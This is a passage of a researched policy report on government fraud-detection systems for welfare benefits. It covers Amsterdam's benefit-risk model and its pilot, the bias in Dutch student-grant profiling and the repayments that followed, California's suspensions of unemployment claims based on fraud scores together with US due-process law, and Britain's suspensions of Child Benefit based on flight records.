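The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last one suggests the opposite. The results conflict because about 60% of non-Dutch applications in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, making a model fairer by one measure tends to make it less fair by another. The labels came from past investigations and were partly subjective, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect bias.

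The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They were more likely to send women than men for needless investigation, and slightly less likely to send non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

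To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse among applications with nothing to investigate. On old applications, this removed almost all of the gap between the two groups. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and others, a gap the city had not tried to correct.

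### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July, according to the Algorithm Register. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias came back in a different form. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city had wanted fewer investigations with better results, but the model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and the investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

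This was partly because more than half of the applications in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. A cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applications, and raising it would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The model completely replaced caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

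The Pulitzer Center reported that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had believed that promising early results vindicated the approach. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the biases that remained in the pilot, but the poor results would have been reason enough. The city still claims in its register that the model can pick out applications better than staff can, though the pilot did not support this.

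### Student grants: three criteria and a home visit

The Dutch student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO looked for these students with a much simpler system than Rotterdam's or Amsterdam's. It gave more risk points to students who were younger, in vocational education or living closer to their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

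*Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes how the computer sorted students into six risk categories. DUO staff then went through the list, looked at each student's living situation and decided whom to visit. An outside firm visited the address or questioned people nearby and sent DUO a report. If DUO concluded that the student did not live there, it reclaimed the grant and could add a fine.

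When journalists reported in 2023 that the checks fell mainly on students with a migration background, DUO replied that the algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer. That was true, but the system could still be discriminatory. Under European law, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the authority cannot show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

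An audit using national statistics found that the computer put students with a non-European migration background in the high-risk group twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then selected them for a home visit six times as often. Because staff worked from the computer's list, the sixfold gap probably includes part of the earlier twofold gap. Even so, selection by staff made the bias worse. The auditors found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. The officials' instructions may have contributed to the bias, for example by excluding student houses from visits.

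DUO visited random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and an evaluation of the results showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them as criteria. Distance predicted misuse slightly, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher education. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority also found no objective justification for the criteria.

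DUO could have noticed a possible problem without data on students' ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues tested software that sorts people into groups with similar characteristics and looks for a group the algorithm flags unusually often. It picked out a group with many vocational students living near their parents, which matched the disadvantage that auditors had found using national statistics. Such a result would have given DUO a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

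### Why the state repaid the students

DUO selected nearly 25,000 students for home visits between 2012 and 2023. About 12,000 received a visit but no penalty, and about 10,000 others had to repay grants or pay fines, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). About 45% of visits therefore led to a penalty, but that rate doesn't show how many students had broken the rules. Some students lost their grants based on conversations with neighbours, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*.

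On 29 October 2024, a court in the province of Overijssel ruled in one student's appeal that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because discrimination in the selection process had led to the inspection. DUO could not use that evidence and had no other, so the court annulled the decision.

Two weeks later the minister announced that DUO would reverse all the fines and repayment demands from 2012 onwards. About 80 appeals were pending, and the minister expected DUO to lose them for the same reason. Students whose cases had closed could ask DUO to reopen them, since the discrimination had only recently become known. The minister preferred to repay everyone without making them go to court, and expected this to be cheaper. The government set aside €61 million, including €14 million for administration.

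The repayments go to everyone DUO penalised under the old system, including people who deliberately misused the grant. The minister called repaying those people socially undesirable, but said the decisions against them were also legally unsound.

In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for the harm the decisions had caused. The ministry plans to offer €2,000 plus interest to students who received a penalty and €500 to those who only had a home visit. Students with a penalty can instead ask for an individual assessment, in which their past conduct may count against them. The ministry expects the scheme to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

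### Should a correct finding stand if the selection was unlawful?

Suppose an inspector found that a student had registered at a friend's address and collected the grant for two years while living with her parents. DUO had discriminated in choosing whom to inspect, but the student had still broken the rules.

In *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, Boomsma (2026), a member of parliament for the party JA21, argued that it is unjust to reward people for fraud and asked the government to offer damages only to people whom DUO had wrongly accused. Oddly, the student in the example does get back what she repaid, plus €2,000, while an honest student who let an inspector search her room gets €500. Biased selection also doesn't make an inspector's findings false, such as the finding that nobody was sleeping in the friend's spare room. The state could compensate everyone for the discriminatory inspection and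 still make people repay money they were never entitled to.

One reason to cancel the finding is that DUO did not visit student houses, so another student with an address in one could have done the same thing and kept the money. If the penalties stand, students with a migration background will have been penalised more often than others for the same conduct. An agency that keeps the money from discriminatory searches also has less reason to stop them.

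To repay only the innocent, DUO would also have to identify them, and the ministry says it can no longer establish where students were living years ago. DUO could rely on the old inspection reports, but a court has already refused to accept them in one case. It could instead ask students to prove where they lived in 2014, but that would put the burden of proof on them, as Robodebt did with old payslips.

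Cancelling the findings was therefore the better choice in DUO's case, mainly because the inspections had produced the only evidence. That does not mean an agency must cancel every finding against someone it selected unlawfully. If the student's landlord had independently told DUO that she had never moved in, the case for making her repay the grant would be stronger. The minister likewise based the decision on the particular facts, including the lack of other evidence and DUO's failure to act on earlier warnings. The case for paying damages to people who broke the rules is weaker than the case for cancelling their penalties, and the individual assessments at least let officials consider what a student did.

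### Random checks instead of profiles

Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students for inspection at random, leaving out a few vulnerable groups. Random selection usually takes more visits to find each case of misuse, but DUO probably lost little by switching because its old criteria predicted misuse poorly.

In 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism recommended that the government stop using data to profile people altogether and instead check everyone or a random sample, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026). It argued that this would also spare the government the cost of repairing the damage later. The commission said any agency that still wants to use profiles should first show that they are necessary and proportionate and test them for discriminatory effects.

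The education ministry has not ruled out profiles. In 2024 it said that some targeting still seemed necessary for effective checks, and DUO is developing a new process. In a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Hoger onderwijs, studiefinanciering en DUO* (2026), the minister agreed to have outside experts test the whole process, not only the algorithm. The wider test matters because the largest gap between students appeared after DUO's staff had gone through the computer's list.

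## California and United States law: stopping payment before a finding

Rotterdam and Amsterdam sent investigators to look for evidence before cutting anyone's benefit, but California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department (EDD), stopped payments first. Around the start of 2021, it suspended 1.1 million claims that a company's software had marked as suspicious, then asked the claimants to prove who they were. At least 600,000 of the claims were legitimate.

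EDD had made no finding of fraud against these people, but a person who depends on the benefit may fall behind on rent before an official looks at the claim. Since 1970, American courts and Congress have limited when agencies can stop payments before making a finding, but they wrote the main rules long before agencies could buy fraud scores.

### What claimants had to do

In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired Pondera, a fraud detection company owned by Thomson Reuters, to review nearly 10 million unemployment claims from earlier in the pandemic. These claims predated EDD's use of ID.me, a service that checks new applicants' identities. Pondera gave the claims a "fraud score", which EDD used to decide whose payments to stop, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's nonpartisan adviser.

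EDD suspended the accounts before it began sending notices on 6 January 2021. Nearly three weeks later, the Legislative Analyst's Office still could not tell what information EDD had relied on. Its report *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) suggested that legislators ask what the criteria were and who had made the decision.

To get paid again, most claimants had to send ID.me a photo or video of their face, which the company compared with an identity document such as a driving licence. The service was known for long waits, and EDD extended the deadline from 10 days to 30, according to KHSU's *Up to One Million Unemployment Claims Could Face Disqualification, EDD Says* (2021). After claimants passed, EDD took another 7–10 days to check that they met the other conditions for benefits, the Paso Robles Daily News reported. EDD permanently closed the accounts of people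 who did not verify their identity.

This was easier to prove than the five-year-old earnings at issue in Robodebt. But legitimate claimants went several weeks without money, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). The office argued that EDD could have sent the same request first and given people 30 days to respond before stopping payment.

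That would have cost the government money. Suppose the other 500,000 claims were all fraudulent and each paid $330 a week, roughly the average state benefit. Over a four-week grace period, thieves would have received 500,000 × $330 × 4 = $660 million. Suspending payment without notice would instead have withheld $792 million from the 600,000 legitimate claimants over the same four weeks. Both sums are probably too high, since many of the claims were no longer drawing benefits. The government would never have recovered the money paid to thieves, while legitimate claimants would eventually have received theirs, though perhaps too late to keep an apartment.

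### Where the two figures come from

Accounts disagree about who discovered the 600,000 legitimate claims. The legislative analysts' February 2022 brief includes both that figure and the 1.1 million. *The Shakedown State* (Eubanks, 2022) credits the discovery to a "strike team" that California's governor had set up to fix delays at EDD, but the team reported in September 2020, three months before the suspensions.

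News reports at the time gave a larger total of 1.4 million suspended claims. According to the Paso Robles Daily News, EDD sent 1.1 million of these claimants to ID.me. It mailed requests for proof of identity to another 100,000, and told the remaining 200,000 that it had disqualified them or that they had to answer a questionnaire.

Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives the results for the 1.1 million as of 18 February 2021:

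| Result | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

These figures leave about 89,000 claimants unaccounted for. The analysts' later figure of 600,000 means that the score's precision was about 45% if every other claim was fraudulent, and lower otherwise.

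Many of the claimants who didn't respond were probably fraudsters. A thief using a stolen Social Security number can't easily produce a matching face, so silence was better evidence of fraud here than in Michigan, where people were asked about their own honesty. But the analysts point out that some claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to log in, while others may have given up after failing to get documents to EDD. EDD counted both groups as fraudsters when it estimated that fraud had cost the regular state programme $1.3 billion. The analysts used the strike team's findings to put the figure at perhaps $100 million.

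EDD treated missing responses the same way in many claims beyond the scored ones. During the pandemic it disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because claimants had supposedly not answered requests for information. Meanwhile, each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's action 78% of the time. EDD had reported only 705,000 disqualifications and denials to the legislature because it left out people it had rejected on procedural grounds.

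### The losses to pandemic fraud

EDD had good reason to worry about fraud. Congress had created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for self-employed workers, who had no employer to confirm their earnings and could backdate their claims, so a first payment might be worth several thousand dollars. In Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Nevada and Rhode Island, people filed more unemployment claims in 2020 than there were workers. California's administration estimated that fraudsters may have taken $18.7 billion through PUA in that state.

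Gilman cites a national fraud estimate of $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of the benefits paid, from GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*. This 2023 estimate is still the usual official figure, and the Associated Press cited it in June 2026. Labor Department officials replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department's inspector general had earlier estimated $76 billion. GAO's previous figure was over $60 billion, and AEI's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting* attributes much of the increase from that figure to the inclusion of PUA.

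By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, which was less than a quarter of what they had identified and about 1% of what GAO thinks criminals took. Most of the fraud had not been found. Once a criminal group has moved the money, sending a demand letter to the person whose name the group used will not recover it.

This is a strong argument for checking claims before paying them, but a weaker one for suspending existing claims because of a score. Fraudulent PUA claims in California fell sharply after EDD stopped automatically backdating claims in September 2020, and ID.me may have reduced them further. Both measures applied to new claims, and ID.me also let EDD process more of them without a slow manual review. Manual reviews had done little to stop fraud, and the strike team found that staff uncovered only one fraudulent claim for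 every 500 they flagged for closer examination.

In 2022 the analysts recommended that the legislature refuse to make the Thomson Reuters tools permanent. Since August 2025 EDD has used software from another company, Socure, to verify identity, according to EDD's *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification* (2026).

### The settlement that kept payments going

The Center for Workers' Rights, a legal organisation in Sacramento, sued EDD for stopping people's benefits indefinitely while it investigated whether they were eligible. In late June 2021 about 120,000 claimants had been waiting more than 21 days for an answer, according to KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*. One of them, Katrina Aulaumea-Bullis, had been waiting since February and never learned what was wrong with her form. She and her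 wife left their apartment because they couldn't afford it. After the parties settled in July 2021, she received $5,600.

EDD's *Notice of Class Action Settlement* sets out the new rules for people who have already received at least one payment. If EDD doubts their eligibility for past weeks only, it keeps paying while it investigates. If the doubt concerns current or future weeks, EDD has until the end of the week after it noticed the problem to reach a decision. If it hasn't decided by then, it must make conditional payments and explain what it is reviewing. If it later finds the person ineligible, they owe those payments back as an overpayment, although EDD can waive the debt.

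EDD doesn't have to make conditional payments to a claimant who is fully employed, reported too much income, has an existing disqualification, is serving a penalty for a false statement, or owes money from an earlier overpayment. A claimant who never managed to overturn a wrong debt could therefore lose this protection too.

The settlement covers stopped payments in general and has no rule specific to fraud scores. It would help a claimant whose earnings don't match her employer's report. It is less clear that EDD would have to keep paying someone it suspected of using a stolen identity, the suspicion behind the 2021 suspensions.

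Another settlement covered how EDD notifies people of its decisions. According to Legal Aid at Work's *Major Settlement to Improve EDD's Broken Notification System for Unemployment Benefits* (2025), some people learned of a decision only after EDD had taken their wages or tax refunds. EDD agreed to send decisions by email and text message as well as by post, check addresses against other records, and give clearer reasons.

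### Goldberg and Java

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City violated due process by ending people's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The city had let them object beforehand only in writing. Someone who qualifies for welfare may have nothing else to live on, and without money for food it is hard to fight a decision.

Under *Goldberg*, an agency must give timely notice with its reasons before it ends welfare payments. The recipient can then appear in person, present evidence, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must decide based on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result. To meet this standard, the agency would need evidence that the recipient did not qualify, and a fraud risk score of 0.81 would not be enough.

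The ruling does not guarantee a full hearing before every benefit stops. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to end a man's disability benefit before giving him a hearing. It weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. But officials had already told him what they planned to do and why, and he had been able to answer in writing. Californians with suspended claims had no such chance beforehand.

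The Social Security Act also protects unemployment benefit by requiring states to run their programmes in a way reasonably calculated to ensure full payment "when due". The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), a case against EDD's predecessor. The state had interviewed Judith Java and found her eligible, but it automatically stopped her payments when her former employer appealed. The court held that benefits are due as soon as the state can practicably pay them after hearing both sides, so the state could not withhold them until the appeal ended.

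*Java* does not stop an agency from investigating a claim before the first payment. It is also unclear how far the ruling protected the people whose payments EDD suspended. On federal advice, California had fast-tracked claims in 2020 by paying them before confirming final eligibility, so EDD could argue that it had never made the kind of eligibility finding that Java had received. Eubanks suggests that the suspensions may still have breached the Social Security Act. The Center for Workers' Rights relied on the Act's "when due" requirement in its lawsuit, and the settlement gave claimants something close to what Java had won.

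Even a full hearing settles only one person's case, as in Michigan and Australia. Gilman adds that a hearing is of little use to claimants who cannot see how a system reached its result.

### The 1988 matching law, step by step

In the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, Congress set rules for agencies that compare federal records to check benefit claims. The first three apply before the agencies run a match:

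1. The agencies sign a written agreement that sets out the purpose, the legal authority, the records they will use and the savings they expect. It also covers how they will verify results, protect the data and eventually destroy it.
2. A Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials at each federal agency involved, reviews the agreement and normally requires an analysis of costs and benefits.
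3. The agency publishes a notice at least 30 days ahead and sends the agreement to Congress. Applicants must also learn that the agency may match their information.

Suppose a match then shows that Omar, an invented claimant who receives a federally funded benefit, has an unreported pension of $900 a month. The agency must take three more steps before it can suspend, reduce or end his benefit because of the match:

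4. It independently verifies the pension's amount and dates and Omar's access to it.
5. It sends him a notice of its findings and tells him how to contest them.
6. It waits for the programme's own response period to end, or for 30 days if there isn't one.

The agency can cut Omar's benefit if he doesn't reply, but only if it has already confirmed that the pension exists. Michigan made its default findings without such evidence. A board can waive verification if the data show only who a person is and how much another federal programme paid him, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. An agency can also act sooner if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

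The public notice only helps if it describes the right match. In August 2026 the Education Department published a notice about matching its student loan records with Social Security's disability records, but parts of it described a different match, involving disabled veterans. NASFAA (2026), an association of student aid administrators that supports the programme, asked the department to correct the notice.

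### What falls outside the law

The Act binds federal agencies, and states when they use federal records. It does not apply when a state compares its own unemployment claims with its own wage records, as Michigan did. In those cases claimants depend on the Labor Department's guidance and on state law.

The Act also exempts statistical work, certain tax matches, and checks by law enforcement agencies that have already opened an investigation into a named person. Congress exempted inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, in 2016. A federal agency can compare two of its own files on benefit recipients without following the Act's matching rules.

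Whether a score counts as a match depends on the data behind it. If a vendor scores a state's claims using only state files and information bought from private companies, the Act does not apply, because no federal record is involved. The Act probably doesn't cover a federal agency that runs a prediction model on its own claims either, because the agency isn't comparing its records with another agency's. It is harder to tell whether the Act applies when a score has fifty inputs and one came from a federal match, because the agency might say that it acted on the score and not on the match. Since the analysts could not find out what information EDD had used, it is uncertain whether the Act would cover Pondera's scores.

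If the Act covered such a score, the agency could not verify it just by running the model again. An official would need to find evidence, such as Omar's pension, before stopping his benefit.

### Federal data pooling, 2025–2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records with each other to find waste, fraud and abuse. He also directed agency heads to obtain "immediate, unfettered access to comprehensive data from all state programs" that receive federal money, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025).

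The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, supports this. Citing GAO testimony, AEI attributes about $590 billion of improper payments over four years to agencies' failure to use information they could already access. Improper payments include honest errors, and access alone wouldn't prevent every improper payment, so the figure isn't an estimate of what sharing would save. In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, Weidinger (2026) argues that the links between databases should cover temporary recession programmes as well as permanent ones. This is sensible, since most of California's pandemic fraud occurred in PUA, which had fewer checks than the regular programme.

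The American Civil Liberties Union opposes wide consolidation. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, Venzke (2025) accepts that sharing can bring benefits but warns of surveillance, misuse, security breaches and conflicts with several federal laws. Consolidation could also weaken the 1988 Act without changing its text. If one agency takes over another's files, it may be able to argue that comparing them is now an internal check, which needs no matching agreement or verification under the Act.

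The Treasury's Do Not Pay service checks payments against records such as lists of people who have died. According to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026), a news report based on the Treasury's own statement, the service grew from covering about 4% of federal programmes to 99% in a year. In the 2026 fiscal year, the Treasury screened 1.1 billion payments worth about $3.7 trillion. It stopped about 13,500 of them, worth $175 million, because they would have gone to dead people.

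That is roughly one payment in 81,000, so the check interrupted very few people's income. An official can also confirm whether someone is alive much more easily than whether a prediction of fraud is correct. The statement does not include a count of living people whose payments the Treasury stopped by mistake. At the end of September 2026, the Treasury also began checking who owns the bank account receiving a payment. This would be more useful against the pandemic's identity thieves, who often had real names and Social Security numbers that would pass a simple comparison.

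In March 2026 Trump set up an anti-fraud task force for benefits that states and local governments administer. *Trump Order Signals Tougher Benefits Fraud Probes* (Robinson, Hastings and Weitz, 2026) describes instructions to tighten identity and eligibility checks at the start of a claim and to share more data between governments. The task force is also meant to develop minimum requirements for proof of identity and controls before payment, according to FEDagent's *Data Coordination Key Element in New Federal Fraud Task Force*. More checks before a first payment could prevent theft and later debts, but could also delay money for people who have just lost their jobs.

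In August 2026 more than 20 states and the District of Columbia sued over data collection under a rule about Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the cash welfare programme for poor families. They say the rule would let the federal agency share recipients' immigration status and Social Security numbers across government and possibly with private companies (Izaguirre, 2026, *States sue to block feds from sharing personal data of millions*).

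A separate case concerns SAVE, a system Congress created in 1986 for checking citizenship and immigration status. A district court ruled against the government, and in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused by two votes to one to suspend that ruling during the appeal. The majority in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) said that the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act too late and had not shown that they were likely to succeed. The court has not yet decided the appeal.

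In June 2026 the Labor Department told every governor that it could withhold money for running unemployment programmes if they did not act against fraud, according to ABC News' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). States must still pay benefits "when due", but California's analysts wrote in 2022 that there were no penalties for missing the federal performance targets. A state official deciding whether to suspend a doubtful claim therefore risks more by paying a fraudulent claimant than by paying an honest one two months late.

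## Britain: child benefit stopped on the strength of travel records, 2024–2026

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 people because flight records suggested they had left the country. Like California's unemployment agency, HMRC stopped the payments before asking for proof. About 60% of them were still entitled to the money.

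HMRC had tried the scheme on a smaller scale in 2024, when it began by checking its own payroll records to rule out people who were clearly still working in Britain. It dropped this check before expanding the scheme. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament.

### Why HMRC wanted travel data

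Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. It pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child, at 2026–27 rates. HMRC checks eligibility when a family first claims, but may then have no contact with the parents until the child turns 16. Parents have to report a move abroad themselves. If they forget or decide not to, the payments can continue for years.

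HMRC put its losses from Child Benefit fraud and error at £200 million for 2023–24, or 1.6% of spending, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarises parliamentary documents. The estimate rose to £270 million, or 2.0%, for 2024–25. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave the same figure for 2025–26 in a letter to MPs. Most of the lost money goes to people who haven't reported a change, such as a teenager leaving school, a child moving to another household or the family moving abroad. HMRC originally estimated that claimants who had left the country cost it £10–30 million a year, a deliberately cautious figure that excluded the payments they would have received in later years.

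### What a flight record can show

Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before a flight. The record therefore shows only that someone intended to travel, and it can remain in the data if the person falls ill and cancels. Britain collects border-control data only when people arrive, and those records weren't on the systems the Home Office used for sharing data. The scheme also relied only on flight records at first, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or Channel Tunnel train could appear to still be abroad.

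The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not settle where someone lived and should only be a starting point for enquiries. The two departments looked for absences of at least 12 weeks. Entitlement normally ends after eight weeks abroad, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, so a real absence of 12 weeks or more was good evidence of a wrong claim. But it was hard to tell a real absence from a trip whose return journey nobody had recorded.

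Orla, a hypothetical nurse in Derry, flies from Belfast to Spain for a week in 2022. She returns through Dublin and takes a bus across the Irish border, where no one records her entry. The travel data shows her leaving the United Kingdom and not coming back, even though HMRC's payroll records show that she has worked in Derry every month since.

HMRC investigated 826 claimants in Northern Ireland during the 2025 rollout, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible, according to Marks. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases should have been enough to notice a gap this wide if anyone had counted Northern Ireland's results separately. The pilot's payroll check would have hidden part of the gap by removing people like Orla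 before an enquiry began.

### The pilot and the rollout compared

For the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, about 2% of the sample. HMRC removed 79 of these in routine checks, for example because the claimant had died or no longer received the benefit.

Experienced compliance staff then looked for signs of continuing work in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. This took some judgement, because a payment in the records might be a pension or come from an international employer. HMRC suspended child benefit for everyone this check had not ruled out and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK.

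The NAO compared the results with those of the 2025 rollout, as they stood in April 2026:

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Cleared by an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |

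HMRC found that 61% of the people whose payments it suspended in the pilot were ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. According to Beyond the Vote, HMRC had initially reported a better result, saying in November 2025 that nearly three-quarters of enquiries had found a problem. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that 15 investigators had removed 2,600 people from the benefit and stopped £17 million in wrong payments, but the NAO's figures are 2,245 people and about £15 million.

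HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments at once. The same result means that 39% of the people it suspended were eligible, even with the payroll check in place. In its equality assessment, HMRC said that eligible claimants would face a "small additional administrational burden", which it considered better than asking every family to reconfirm its claim periodically. This description leaves out the weeks without money. Families that reconfirm their claims while payments continue lose only some time.

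### What changed before the rollout

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people from its tax credits operation, who were used to compliance work. They weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry. HMRC would therefore suspend someone's benefit and demand proof of residence before checking employment records it already held. Marks told MPs in January 2026 that HMRC had moved the check to streamline the operation, but HMRC told the NAO that staffing was the main reason.

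HMRC also changed its forms. Under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the European Union, some people living in Europe can still receive Child Benefit, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. HMRC therefore wrote a 14-page form with 73 questions: 32 about the claimant and child, 27 about the claimant's partner and 14 about where the claimant habitually lived. It sent this form to everyone whose flagged trip was to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whatever their nationality. People who had flown elsewhere received a form about half as long, with 18 questions.

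HMRC had not tested the long form or consulted its own customer service specialists about it. It cannot say how many people received the form but believes most did. Orla would have received it because of her week in Spain. HMRC routinely asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor, so she would also have had to look for a three-year-old booking.

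The other change was unintended. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office's matching for the rollout went back five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. Searching further back brought in older trips that were harder to document, and made HMRC more likely to investigate a parent over an absence that ended before the child was born.

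### Who made the decisions

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. HMRC said they had felt empowered to do so. An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that no committee had to approve the move from pilot to rollout. Nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes.

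HMRC needed approval from an outside body to use the data. The Debt and Fraud Information Sharing Review Board, which the Cabinet Office and the Treasury jointly chair, examines data-sharing plans under the Digital Economy Act. HMRC presented the pilot results to the board in April 2025 and asked in June to make the scheme permanent. The board approved the request in July, but HMRC had not told it what the workshop had decided.

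The NAO found that HMRC had no duty to report changes it would make after the pilot. The board considers whether departments may share data and whether the sharing is necessary and proportionate, but each department decides what to do with the matches. HMRC argued that the payroll check came after the data sharing and so fell outside the board's remit.

This is a narrow way to judge proportionality. The board's evidence was a 61% hit rate from a process that included an upfront payroll check, but HMRC's staff had already decided not to use that process. The board told the NAO that it expects to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout. The board now asks departments every year whether they have made any.

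### Why suspending by hand did not protect claimants

The Home Office returned 40,537 matches for the rollout. HMRC removed 2,077 in routine checks and opened enquiries on 23,794, leaving about 14,700 for later. It began in August by opening a few hundred enquiries a week and sped up from mid-September.

HMRC told the NAO that it did not use automated decision-making. Staff suspended each person's payments by hand, following guidance, and made the final decisions about eligibility.

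But the staff who opened the cases had only a travel match and the results of a few routine checks to review. HMRC had stopped them from checking payroll records, the evidence most likely to contradict the match, because they lacked the experience to do it. Suspension was also the standard step when an enquiry opened. An official could therefore follow the guidance correctly in Orla's case and still stop her benefit.

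Staff did consider evidence later, when claimants sent it in, and they cleared thousands of people. By then those people had already lost payments.

The scheme's managers were also slow to see what was happening. They counted ineligible claims and money saved but had no target or direct measure for how the scheme affected claimants. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but calls from people under enquiry increased from early October, and HMRC realised around the middle of the month that it had a problem. It opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped opening them at the end of the month.

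### The repair

HMRC then trained the new staff to do a simplified version of the payroll check, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 people's payments. It let others confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, and gave everyone another four weeks to respond. It apologised and backdated the payments of people it found eligible.

In his evidence to MPs, Marks presented the missing payroll check as the error behind the wrongful suspensions. It was a serious error, but the check, when finally made, cleared only 5,327 of the roughly 14,000 eligible people. The other 8,829 had to go through an enquiry. Payroll records don't cover the self-employed, and a parent at home with young children may have no wages.

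Checking payroll records first would probably have spared more than 5,327 people. Some employed claimants may have proved their eligibility before staff reached their payroll records, and HMRC could not completely separate them from those cleared by the records, according to *Child Benefit*, a written answer by a Treasury minister, Tomlinson (2026). Even so, thousands of eligible people would probably have lost their payments under the pilot's process too, because it also suspended payments immediately.

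A family with two children loses £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, or about £360 over eight weeks. HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible people waiting into the new year. HMRC could not tell the NAO how long people had waited on average. In press reports, claimants described the sudden loss of income, demands for repayment and distress at having to hand over bank statements and medical records.

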